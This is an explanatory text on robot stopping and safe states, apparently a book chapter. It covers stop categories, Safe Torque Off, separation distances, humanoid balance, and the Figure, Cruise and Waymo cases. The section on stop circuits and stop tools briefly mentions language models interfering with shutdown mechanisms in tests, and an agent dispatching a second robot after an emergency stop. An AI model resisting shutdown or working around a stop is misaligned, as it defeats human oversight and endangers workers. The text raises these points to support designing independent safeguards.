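An emergency stop is a stop that a person deliberately triggers to avert harm, usually by hitting a red button. A worker who sees the example arm carrying bleach toward the bucket of acid can still stop it this way, even if every automatic check has allowed the movement. Because a person recognises the danger, an emergency stop can deal with dangers that no engineer thought of. But the arm keeps moving until someone notices the danger and stops it.

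### Who starts the stop

Besides emergency stops, machines have protective stops and normal stops. In a protective stop, the machine stops itself because a safeguard has detected danger, such as a worker stepping onto a pressure mat. A normal stop ends ordinary work, for example when a robot arm has put away the last wrench. All three can look the same, but they have different requirements.

| | Normal stop | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
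|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The program, the agent or an operator | A safeguard | A person |
| How often | Many times a day | Possibly at every handover | Rarely |
| How work resumes | With the next start command | Automatically or after a manual reset, depending on the safeguard | After a manual reset and a separate start command |

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the function to be available at all times and to override every other function of the machine. It also requires a reliability rating of at least performance level c and forbids designers from using an emergency stop in place of other safeguards. The rating covers only the equipment, but a stop also depends on someone noticing the danger. If a worker notices nine dangers out of ten, even a perfect circuit won't stop the machine for the tenth. A button that nobody presses for a year can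 fail without anyone finding out, so it needs regular tests.

### Cutting the power or braking first

Another standard, IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories according to what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens | In the example arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine removes power from the motors at once | The arm coasts until friction or a mechanical brake stops it |
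| 1 | The motors brake the machine, and then the power goes off | The arm brakes in 0.2 s and then loses power |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine, and the power stays on | The arm brakes in 0.2 s and holds its position |

A category 0 stop can make the arm travel further, because a motor without power can't brake. If the arm had no mechanical brake and friction slowed it by only 1 m/s every second, the hand would coast for 50 cm from full speed, compared with 10 cm when the motors brake it. Some machines, such as legged robots, also need power to stay upright and would fall over.

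Category 1 relies on the motor drive to brake correctly, but a faulty drive may be the reason for the stop. In the earlier fault, the motors push the hand forward with 100 N while it is already moving at 1 m/s, so it reaches 2 m/s by the end of the 0.1 s reaction time. If the safety controller then waits another 0.2 s for braking that never happens, the hand reaches 4 m/s. A better design monitors the hand's speed during braking and cuts the power as soon as the hand fails to slow as expected.

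An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so the motors always end up without power. Category 2, which keeps the motors powered, suits protective stops that happen often. For instance, a robot arm could hold out a wrench, stop, and stay still while a worker takes it. The safety controller has to keep checking the arm's position during this time and cut the power if the robot's hand moves more than a few millimetres.

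### Safe Torque Off

Most modern motor drives remove power through a function called Safe Torque Off (STO). An electric motor turns because its drive switches transistors on and off in sequence, which creates a rotating magnetic field. STO blocks the switching signals, so the transistors stay off, the field disappears and the motor can't produce torque, whatever the policy or motion controller commands.

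The drive usually has two safe torque off (STO) inputs and can run the motor only while both carry a voltage. Pressing the emergency stop button removes that voltage, and so does a broken wire or a dead power supply. STO acts faster than a switch in the mains supply because the drive's capacitors store energy that can keep feeding the motor briefly after the switch opens.

STO doesn't brake the arm or hold it up. It also leaves dangerous voltages inside the drive, so an electrician still has to disconnect the supply before touching the wiring. Even with STO active, a permanent-magnet motor can jerk by up to 180° divided by its number of pole pairs if two particular transistors fail as short circuits. With four pole pairs and a gearbox that reduces the motion a hundredfold, the joint would turn by 0.45°, and a hand 0.8 m away would move about 6 mm. That movement is harmless in open space but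 could injure a finger that is already caught.

The example robot's wheels have their own drives, and the emergency stop has to act on those too, because an arm with no power can still hit someone if its base keeps rolling.

### Why restarting needs a separate act

Releasing the red button must not start the arm. The person who pressed it may have done so because a colleague's sleeve was caught, and someone else may release it without knowing that. A restart therefore takes several steps:

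1. Someone checks that nobody is in danger.
2. They release the button, usually by twisting or pulling it.
3. They press a reset button at a place from which they can see the whole danger area.
4. They give a separate start command.

Designers often make the reset take effect when the person lets go of the reset button, so that a button jammed in the pressed position can't reset anything.

A learned policy may keep proposing movements while the arm has no power. If it moves the target another 10 cm ten times a second and the motion controller adds up these movements, the target will be 20 m away after 20 s, and the arm will lurch toward it when the power returns. During a stop, the robot should discard every waiting command, including the rest of any action chunk, and then restart from a new image and the arm's measured position.

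After a protective stop, the arm may sometimes resume by itself. This is reasonable if a pressure mat covers the entire floor within the arm's reach, because an empty mat then means nobody is standing there. It is unsafe if the safeguard covers only the entrance. A worker who walks through a light beam and stops beside the arm no longer interrupts the beam, so the arm would start moving again with the worker next to it.

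### From danger to standstill

A protective stop takes time even though no person has to react. The first three rows of this table show one plausible split of the example arm's 0.1 s reaction time. The last column assumes a person is walking toward the arm at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used for calculations in ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards.

| Stage | Time | Arm's hand moves | Person moves |
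|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor completes a scan | 0.04 s | 4 cm | 6.4 cm |
| The safety controller evaluates it | 0.02 s | 2 cm | 3.2 cm |
| The stop signal reaches the drive and takes effect | 0.04 s | 4 cm | 6.4 cm |
| The arm brakes | 0.20 s | 10 cm | 32 cm |
| Total | 0.30 s | 20 cm | 48 cm |

The arm therefore has to begin its stop while the person is still at least this far away:

(1.6 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.1) + 0.10 = 0.48 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.68 m

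The first term is the distance the person walks, the second is the distance the hand moves before braking, and the third is the distance it moves while braking. The person's walking distance makes up most of the total, so a strong brake helps mainly by shortening the time they walk before the hand stops. The total also rises quickly with the arm's speed. In the next table, the reaction time and braking force are constant.

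| Speed of the arm's hand | Time to stop | Minimum separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.27 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.20 s | 0.40 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.30 s | 0.68 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.50 s | 1.40 m |

Slow detection also increases the minimum separation. The hand and the person approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so every extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 26 cm. If a camera-based person detector needed 0.2 s longer than the scanner to confirm a detection, the minimum separation would grow from 0.68 to 1.2 m.

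These distances leave out the person's reach and any error in measuring where the person and the arm are. A scanner near the floor detects legs, but an outstretched hand may be much closer to the arm. ISO 13855 has traditionally added at least 0.85 m for reach. With a further 0.1 m for measurement error, the example arm would have to begin stopping when the worker's legs were 1.63 m away.

An arm moving at 1 m/s must stop at that full distance from a worker, so it can't hand over a wrench at that speed. It can either stop first and let the worker take the wrench from its stationary hand, or move slowly enough for contact to be tolerable.

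### What a person with a button can and cannot do

A person who takes 1 s to notice a danger and press a button adds a metre to the arm's movement:

(1 × 1) + (1 × 0.1) + 0.10 = 1.2 m

The hand could easily have hit the worker by then. A one-second reaction time is also optimistic for someone who is concentrating on another job. The operator in the Tempe crash began to steer only 0.02 s before impact. If the button is 2 m away, walking to it adds 1.25 s, and the hand travels 2.45 m in total.

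An enabling switch saves some of this time. The arm can move only while a person holds the switch lightly in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. If this cut the delay to half a second, the arm would still travel 70 cm. The switch suits engineers trying out a new policy, but a worker who needs both hands can't hold one.

An emergency stop can't replace a speed limit, a force limit or a protective stop. It also comes too late to soften a blow, as does any braking that starts after contact. When designers decide whether a robot arm is safe enough, they should assume that nobody will press the button.

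The button is much more useful against harm that develops slowly or continues. At 0.1 m/s, the arm carrying the bleach would travel only 11 cm during the same 1 s delay and the stop that followed. If the bucket were 50 cm away, the worker could hesitate and still prevent the pour. The button can also stop an arm that keeps repeating a wrong movement, or cut the motor force on a trapped hand. All of this requires someone present who understands what is happening, so the button can't be relied on when a household robot is alone with a toddler.

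### The Figure AI lawsuit

An emergency stop is part of a California legal dispute over humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoids for factories and homes. He sued the company in federal court on 21 November 2025, claiming that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

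Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes a complaint in which Gruendel alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. He then pushed for an emergency stop button to protect staff working near the robots. In his account, the company seemed to cooperate but then more or less abandoned the effort.

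Gruendel also alleges that Figure removed or downgraded an emergency-stop certification and that employees stood near the robots without reliable stop controls (*‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, 2025). He had recommended in writing that the company keep a certified emergency stop, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note on the case by the law firm DDG. An uncertified button may work just as well as a certified one, but the company would lose outside evidence that it works.

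The alleged impact tests show why an emergency stop button would not have been enough. Gruendel says that in July 2025 a robot struck with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. DigiconAsia puts that fracture force at 890 N, so the blow would have exceeded 1,780 N, compared with the 65 N that ISO/TS 15066 permits for the face. An employee with a button might have prevented a second blow, but probably not the first. Another of Gruendel's alleged requests, "immediate action to distance personnel from the robots", would have protected people from the first blow.

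A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says that when Figure fired him, five weeks after a raise and a positive review, it cited a change in business direction.

No court had tested any of the claims at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). A verdict might not settle whether the emergency stop was adequate. As DDG explains, one of the California laws at issue protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. Gruendel could therefore win under that law without proving that the emergency stop was inadequate, and Figure could win by showing that it fired him for other reasons.

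### Wireless stops and lost signals

A humanoid or wheeled robot can move away from an emergency stop button on the wall, and people may be very reluctant to reach for one on the robot's body. Many mobile robots therefore come with a portable wireless stop button.

A wired stop circuit carries a current all the time, and the machine stops if the current is interrupted. A wireless button has to work in a similar way, so its transmitter regularly sends a message that permits the robot to run. If it transmitted only when someone pressed the button, a flat battery or a steel door could keep the message from reaching the robot, which would carry on. Pressing the button ends the permission messages and immediately sends a stop message. If the stop message is lost, the robot still stops when the permission messages fail to arrive.

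The designer then has to choose how many missing messages to tolerate. The table assumes 20 messages a second and a radio link that loses 1% of them at random.

| The arm stops after | Longest extra delay | Extra movement at 1 m/s | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missing message | 0.05 s | 5 cm | About 700 an hour |
| 2 in a row | 0.10 s | 10 cm | About 7 an hour |
| 3 in a row | 0.15 s | 15 cm | One in 14 hours |
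| 4 in a row | 0.20 s | 20 cm | One in 1,400 hours |

Waiting for four missing messages seems reasonable for a button, since 0.2 s is small beside the second a person needs to press it. It would be less suitable for a wireless person detector, because it would add 52 cm to the minimum separation. False stops would be more common than in the table, because real radio links tend to lose messages in bursts, for example when the robot drives behind a metal rack.

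Jamming the radio stops the robot, which is inconvenient but usually safe. Forged permission messages are more dangerous because they could keep the robot running after someone has pressed the stop button. The messages therefore need a secret key and a counter, as signed sensor readings do.

In an emergency, a worker may grab a portable stop button that is switched off or belongs to the wrong robot. ISO 13850 requires designers to prevent confusion between active and inactive buttons, for instance with a button that lights up red only when it is active.

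A robot arm on a factory floor can sensibly stop when it loses its signal, but a drone in the air needs enough onboard control to land instead.

### Stopping a fleet, or a model in a data centre

Workers need to know which machines an emergency stop button will stop. If one button stopped all 50 robots in a warehouse, a worker might hesitate to press it over a minor worry. If it stopped only one, the worker would first have to work out which robot was misbehaving. A workable compromise is usually to divide the floor into zones and have each button stop everything within sight of it.

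A company might also need to stop every robot it has sold, for example after discovering that a software update makes the policy ignore people in yellow jackets. A single stop command would be unreliable, because if 1% of 1,000 robots were out of contact, ten would keep working. The company can instead issue short-lived permissions to run, as a wireless stop button does, though each one lasts longer. If each permission lasts a minute, a robot that can't renew it stops within a minute, whether or not it receives a stop command.

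The drawback is that a failed server can halt the whole fleet. Permissions that last an hour would survive most outages but would let the faulty robots work for up to another hour. A fleet stop is too slow to save someone in an arm's path, so it can give each robot time to put down its load and park. It also needs strong protection against misuse, such as approval from two people. Anyone should be able to use a local button without a password or approval, because someone's hand may be trapped.

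When the policy runs in a data centre, shutting down the model doesn't necessarily stop the robot, which may still be carrying out an action chunk or running a control program that the model wrote earlier. A controller on the robot therefore has to reject old commands and brake when new ones stop arriving, and the emergency stop has to act directly on the robot without going through a network.

Cutting power to a robot arm doesn't stop the AI agent controlling it, which can still call its other tools. It might start a pump, or send a second robot to finish the job that made the worker press the stop button. The emergency stop should therefore also trigger a message that suspends the agent's access to all its equipment. That message may take a second or two to arrive, so any equipment that could hurt the same worker needs to be on the same stop circuit.

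### A stop circuit and a stop tool

Developers can also give an agent a tool called "stop", which the agent calls when it detects a problem or when someone tells it to stop. Unlike a stop circuit, this tool works only if the agent calls it.

| | Stop circuit | Stop tool |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A person or a safeguard opens the circuit | The agent calls the tool |
| What has to work | The button or sensor, the safety controller and the drive's STO function | The model, its computer, any network, the tool's software and the motion controller |
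| If the signal disappears | The arm stops | The arm may continue |
| If the agent is wrong about the danger | The arm still stops | The agent may never call the tool |

A language model can also be too slow to act on a shout of "stop". One as slow as those Berman and colleagues tested could take up to 5 s to respond. A faster model would shorten the delay, but the shout would still have to pass through a microphone and speech recognition before the model could interpret it.

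Some language models have interfered with software shutdown mechanisms in tests. A stop circuit that meets the five conditions for independence doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A red button doesn't guarantee this, because if it plugs into the policy's computer and a program there reads it, it is still a software shutdown mechanism.

A stop tool is still worth having. An agent may be the first to notice that a bottle is leaking, and a normal stop at that point could prevent an emergency. Designers can also let the agent trigger the stop circuit, as long as it has no way to close the circuit again. This means that neither the software nor the robot's arm can be able to operate the reset button.

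## When stopping is itself dangerous

An emergency stop removes power from a machine's motors to make the machine safer, but many machines are not safer without power. A safe state is a condition in which the machine can remain without unacceptable risk to people, and which conditions are safe depends on the machine and its surroundings.

### Six machines without power

| Machine | What happens when the power goes off | Safer response |
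|---|---|---|
| Bolted arm, touching nobody | Spring-loaded brakes lock the joints, and the arm stays where it is | Brake, then cut the power |
| Arm clamping a hand against a bench | The brakes lock, and the hand stays trapped | Stop pushing and back away slightly |
| Walking robot | It falls over | Keep balancing, sit or kneel, then cut the power |
| Drone | It drops | Land somewhere clear |
| Car in traffic | It coasts, with heavier steering, and stops wherever it happens to be | Slow down, and leave the lane if the way is clear |
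| Chemical reactor | Cooling and stirring stop, but the reaction continues | Stop adding ingredients and keep cooling |

The first two rows could describe the same arm a second apart. Under the contact limits used earlier, a hand pressed with 140 N compresses by only about 2 mm, so backing the arm off by a centimetre would free it. But the controller has to determine which direction is away from the hand, and it may not be able to if a broken joint sensor caused the accident. A colleague can instead release the brakes by hand, as long as someone supports the arm, which may otherwise sink onto the trapped hand.

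A 1.5 kg drone that loses power at a height of 20 m hits the ground two seconds later with about 290 J of energy, so it normally has to keep its motors running until it lands. But if it is flying out of control toward a crowd, cutting its power over an empty field may be the least bad choice.

In a reactor, the danger comes from the chemicals, not the motors. Suppose an AI agent runs a 10-litre vessel of watery liquid in which a reaction gives off 1 kW of heat. Without cooling, the liquid warms by about 1.4 °C a minute, and most reactions speed up as they warm. Plant engineers therefore choose valves that move to a safe position when power fails. One spring closes the feed valve, and another opens the cooling-water valve. The water also needs pressure, either from a raised tank or from a pump with its own power supply. An emergency stop that cut power to everything in the room could make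 matters worse by stopping the pump.

### Why a walking robot needs power to stand

A table stands without power because its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its legs. A two-legged robot has a much smaller area under its feet, and while it walks, its centre of mass is often outside that area. It avoids falling by putting a foot in the right place in time.

A simple model gives the right place. Treat the robot as a weight at height h on a light leg, moving forward at speed v. If the foot lands a distance d ahead of the weight, gravity slows the weight as it rises toward the point above the foot. The deceleration is gx/h when the remaining distance is x, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The weight comes to rest exactly above the foot if

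½v² = ½(g/h)d², so d = v√(h/g)

To stop in one step, a robot walking at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m up must place its foot 30 cm ahead of its centre of mass. If the foot lands closer, the robot tips forward over it and needs another step. At 0.1 m/s, the distance is only 3 cm, less than the length of a foot, so the robot can stop without stepping. Cutting the power in mid-stride prevents the step that would have stopped the fall.

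Engineers call this point the capture point. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, discusses it as one of several possible measures of stability. The group's most important finding for emergency stops is that braking every joint and switching off the power, a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, isn't necessarily safe for a humanoid. The locked robot may topple like a statue, and without brakes it would slump.

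Prather and Keller put the average current humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. If its centre of mass fell from 0.9 m to 0.15 m, it would release nearly 500 J, about a hundred times the energy of the example arm at full speed. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, but a chest can absorb only about 1.6 J before the force exceeds the contact limit. After falling, the robot could also pin down a toddler or a frail person.

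### How Digit learned to stop without falling

Agility Robotics makes the two-legged robot Digit, which moves bins and parts in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit's stop changed. At first, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost contact with the controller. Cutting the power when the signal disappears is sensible for a wheeled base, but it created a new hazard for a robot on two legs.

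Agility next added a safety controller to Digit and gave the robot a category 1 stop, which cuts power to the motors only after they have brought the machine to rest. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the actuators stay powered so that the robot can stop gently without falling over. A loss of communication now triggers the same stop. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), the new controller provides safety functions that meet performance level d.

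That rating covers less here than it does for an arm, because a highly reliable controller can always start the stop on time and still not prevent a fall. If the example arm fails to slow down during a category 1 stop, the safety controller can cut the power early and let mechanical brakes stop it. If Digit loses its balance while settling, cutting the power ensures that it falls. The balance software, motion sensors, motor drives and battery all have to keep working for another second or two, so they become part of the trusted base.

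Prather and Keller add that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance. A robot can fall with every part working if someone bumps it or the floor is wet, so they prefer to measure how often it balances successfully. One measure can be converted to the other. If a robot makes a safety stop every 10 hours and falls in one stop out of 100, it falls once every 1,000 hours. If every such fall endangered someone, reaching even the weak end of level d would require no more than one fall in 100,000 stops. Keeping people away loosens that limit, which is one reason Agility has kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

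### What Digit 5 does when it detects people

Agility announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 and says it can work near people without those barriers. The company lists three responses: "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). In the promotional video, the robot drops down when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). News coverage compared this to cowering, but the robot sits because a seated robot has less far to fall and may not need power to stay up.

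Sitting works only if the robot detects the person early enough. Suppose, for illustration, that detection takes 0.3 s and sitting takes 1.5 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 2.9 m in that time. Someone who came round a corner 2 m away would reach the robot while it was still lowering itself, and a robot halfway to the floor may be less able to step aside than one standing still. The choice between stopping and sitting therefore depends on perception. Agility runs Digit 5's human detection on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer, part of the Halos platform. NVIDIA launched the core Halos software for IGX Thor in early access for registered developers.

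Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety". In a talk that Tech Briefs reported, Melonee Wise, then an executive at the company, said that a collaborative robot and a person can touch the same object at the same time, while a cooperatively safe robot only shares the space. Digit 5 would therefore not be suited to handing a wrench to a worker, as the example arm does. Wise said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids at the time.

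The evidence that Digit 5 has reached that goal still consists mostly of claims by its maker, Agility Robotics. In November 2025 the company announced that an earlier Digit had passed an "OSHA-recognized" field inspection at a customer's site. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, recognises testing laboratories but doesn't certify robots. An inspection of one installation of an older model also doesn't show that the new one reliably detects people.

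Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, and that earlier models had to stay behind barriers. Those hours are good evidence that Digit can do useful work. But even with no dangerous failures, they would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than once in about 22,000 hours, which corresponds to performance level a. They also provide very little evidence of how the robot behaves among people, because the barriers kept people out.

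Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that the safety company FORT Robotics will supply a handheld stop pendant and systems that extend detection beyond Digit 5's own sensors, so Agility isn't relying on the robot's judgement alone. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so customers still have time to ask for measured results.

### What the IEEE group proposed

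The IEEE report makes recommendations to the bodies that write standards. One of its more useful ideas is a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a power loss. More than 60 people worked on the report for over a year, according to *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025).

| Level | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power at once | A walking robot falls |
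| 1 | Applies brakes to absorb energy | A locked robot may still topple |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is nearby | It may curl up onto someone |
| 3 | Examines its surroundings, then moves to a safe state | Perception may be what failed |
| 3-1 | Does the same even after losing its main power source | It needs reserve power as well |
| 4 | Always moves so that a failure would not endanger anyone | It may have to work slowly or refuse some tasks |

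The group offered the descriptions as an example for a future committee, while the weaknesses follow from how each response works. Level 4 is the most attractive because nothing has to work after the failure. But the robot needs to know where people are before the failure, and if one worker stands in front of it and another behind, it can plan to fall away from both only if there is clear space to one side.

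A simpler precaution is to keep people out of the space the robot could fall into. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended in the direction it is moving. When someone enters the zone, the robot keeps both feet on the ground. For the average humanoid, the zone covers about 8 m² even when standing still, which is a large area in a warehouse aisle and more floor than many kitchens have.

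The report also notes that stopping can break the usual rule that a stop must not introduce new hazards, because a robot may have to swing an arm or take a step to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone. The group concludes that standards have to set an acceptable risk, since they can't demand that a balancing robot never fall. When the report appeared, there was no standard test of whether a robot's balance was good enough to meet that requirement.

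### ISO 25785-1 is still a draft

The gap in existing standards is partly due to their scope. According to the case for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

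*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a family home. It also leaves out the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as acids. A second part will cover how to integrate these robots into a particular application.

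In mid-2026, the document was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that consultation had begun. Once the committee reaches consensus, the document becomes a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. A final draft then goes to a confirmation vote (ISO, June 2026 bulletin). Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work. That timeline points to completion in mid-2028, at least half a year after Digit 5 is due to ship.

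Until then, nobody can certify a humanoid to ISO 25785-1, although an outside body can still assess individual safety functions or a whole installation against other standards. Agility is helping to write ISO 25785-1. Its experience is valuable because few companies have seen a safety system make a humanoid fall, but it also sells humanoids and so has a commercial interest in the standard.

### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

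A car can stand still without power, so its safe state seems easier to find. But on the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise stopped in San Francisco, then started moving again to find a better place to stop.

1. A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The driver fled.
2. The Cruise car braked, but too late, and hit her at about 30 km/h.
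3. It stopped with her underneath.
4. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. For that kind of crash, the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic.
5. The car drove on for about 6 m at up to about 12 km/h, dragging her.
6. It stopped again and stayed there. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but didn't classify or track them. The car finally stopped because one wheel was spinning against her leg and the software mistook this for a faulty wheel sensor, which required an immediate stop.

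Pulling over is usually a reasonable rule, because a car standing in a lane at night can cause a second crash. But Cruise was wrong to let its car move again when it had just hit something it could no longer locate. A person thrown in front of a car and no longer visible ahead may well be under it. After a collision, the car should stay still unless there is positive evidence that the space beneath and around it is clear, even if it blocks the road until someone can look. Cruise took a step toward this in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after this kind of crash.

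California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because regulators said the company had withheld the fact that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Staying put also causes problems when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and traffic backed up behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

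Three days after the power cut, Waymo explained that its software treats a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the cut. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut led to so many requests at once that answers came late, and the cars waited where they were.

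A small calculation shows how quickly this gets out of hand. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars and 20 remote workers, and each request takes half a minute to answer. On an ordinary day, each moving car asks once every 100 minutes. The workers receive about 5 requests a minute and could handle 40, so only two or three cars are waiting at any moment. In a power cut, each moving car asks every 10 minutes. The queue then grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 40 requests a minute, which happens when 400 are moving and 100 are stopped. Ten times as many requests have produced about 40 times as many stopped cars. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo's were different.)

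Each of those stops is defensible on its own. A car that is unsure about a dark junction is safer waiting a few seconds than guessing, and one waiting car is a minor nuisance. But a safety analysis of a single car usually assumes that other traffic can get round it. When one event stops a hundred cars, they can block each other, the buses and possibly an ambulance. As with three cameras behind one dirty window, a single cause affects them all, but here it triggers the safeguard itself.

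Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks. Operators can also limit how many cars enter an affected area, and have an uncertain car wait before the junction instead of in it. A warehouse needs similar planning, because 50 robots that all stop when the network fails may block the only route to the fire exit.

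### Should every robot have a passive safe state?

One response is that designers shouldn't build robots that need power to be safe. A passive safe state is one that a machine can hold with no power, software or sensors, like a lift held by its brakes. The case for requiring one is strong, because a passive safe state still works when everything else has failed, including things nobody thought to test. A humanoid upper body on a wide, heavy, wheeled base could do much of the lifting and sorting that Digit does, and would stay upright if it lost power.

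But a robot with a stable base can't climb ordinary stairs or step over a cable, and it has to be wide enough not to tip. If the base extends 30 cm in front of a centre of mass 0.9 m high, the robot starts to tip forward when it brakes harder than g × 0.3/0.9, or about 3.3 m/s². A base that extended only 15 cm, to fit between shelves, would halve that limit and double the braking distance. A tall robot on wheels may therefore need to move slowly or carry ballast, and the extra weight makes any collision worse. The demand comes close to banning drones, except very light ones and those with a parachute that opens without power, and even a parachute needs some height to work.

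Nathan Bivans, technology chief of FORT Robotics, argues for nearly the opposite approach in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. He wants robots to judge the situation and respond in proportion, by slowing down or changing route, so that full emergency stops are rare. He is right that a sudden power cut can be worse than the hazard that prompted it. But his proposal relies on wireless links and a site-wide controller, so more things have to work in an emergency, and his company sells safety systems for such robots.

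A workable compromise is to let a robot leave its passive safe state only when it can reliably return. This applies the idea of a recoverable state to power and balance. Digit 5's seated position may be an example, since a robot that sits stably needs power to sit down but not to stay seated. The designer has to show how long the return takes, keep people too far away to reach the robot in that time, and store enough energy for the return. Storing the energy is easy, because a robot that used 500 W for two seconds to sit down would need only 1,000 J, about 2% of the energy in a typical phone battery. It is harder to make sure that the robot can still sit down after a software crash or a leg motor failure.

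How much risk to accept while a robot moves to a stable position depends on who is nearby. Trained adults in a factory can keep their distance while a robot sits down, but a toddler can't. The case for wheels and a low centre of mass is therefore much stronger for home robots, even if it means they can't climb stairs.

A passive safe state, which a machine can hold without power, can still be dangerous in some surroundings. An arm with locked brakes can pin a worker's hand indefinitely, and a taxi parked across a junction can block an ambulance for just as long.

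## Failure injection and what it can prove

Cameras freeze, brakes wear out and wires break, but so rarely that a machine may run for months without a fault that tests its safeguards. In failure injection, engineers cause these faults deliberately and measure how the machine responds. A few days of such tests can replace years of waiting, provided the injected faults resemble real ones.

### What a test has to specify

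For others to repeat and judge a failure-injection test, its specification needs to state the fault, where and when it enters the system, how long it lasts, the task under way and what counts as harm. Reporting only that the arm stopped when its camera froze isn't enough. For the example arm, the camera's driver might repeat one image for 2 s during a handover, starting when the robot's hand is 40 cm from a dummy and moving toward it at 1 m/s. Harm might mean hitting the dummy's hand with more than 280 N.

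*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) describes FailBench, a simulator that reproduces 19 types of failure in household robots, such as a stuck joint, a drifting sensor, a weak grip and a drop in voltage. The user chooses when each failure occurs, how severe it is, how long it lasts, and whether it affects one joint or several.

A fault's effects can depend on where it enters the system and how long it lasts. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, found that random errors in a robot's commands put the arm in very different states from those caused by a locked joint. Training that prepared the VLA π0.5 for several kinds of disturbance, including faulty commands, didn't help when a joint locked. The trained version succeeded in 47.5% of runs and the original in 48.4%. When Jo and colleagues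 locked a joint temporarily, the policy completed fewer tasks the longer the fault lasted, even though the arm worked normally once the joint was released.

Engineers also need to check that the fault they requested is the fault that occurred. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) delayed the information that a language model used to plan a simulated arm's movements. The requested delays went up to 1.5 s, but the simulator had stored only 0.5 s of history, so the actual delay was 0.5 s at every setting. All 15 runs with the language model succeeded, partly because the outdated position was only 2.5 cm off, within the gripper's tolerance. Without Joy's check of the actual delay, the result would have suggested that the arm could tolerate a 1.5 s delay, when it had been tested with only 0.5 s.

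The result of a failure-injection test can depend on how the test defines harm. Joy's safety monitor recorded a violent collision only above 3,000 N, more than ten times the contact limit of 280 N for a blow to the chest. Joy set the threshold that high because ordinary grasping already produced 2,000 to 2,600 N in the simulator. The simulator's contact forces are therefore probably a poor guide to injury.

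Many robot experiments measure only whether the robot completes its task, so a robot that stops safely when its camera freezes counts as a failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and learning for robots, distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task. A safety test has to measure whether the hazard is gone.

### Simulators, test benches and real robots

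| Setting | What is real | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | At most, the robot's software | Thousands of runs with no risk to anyone | Friction, contact and timing are approximate |
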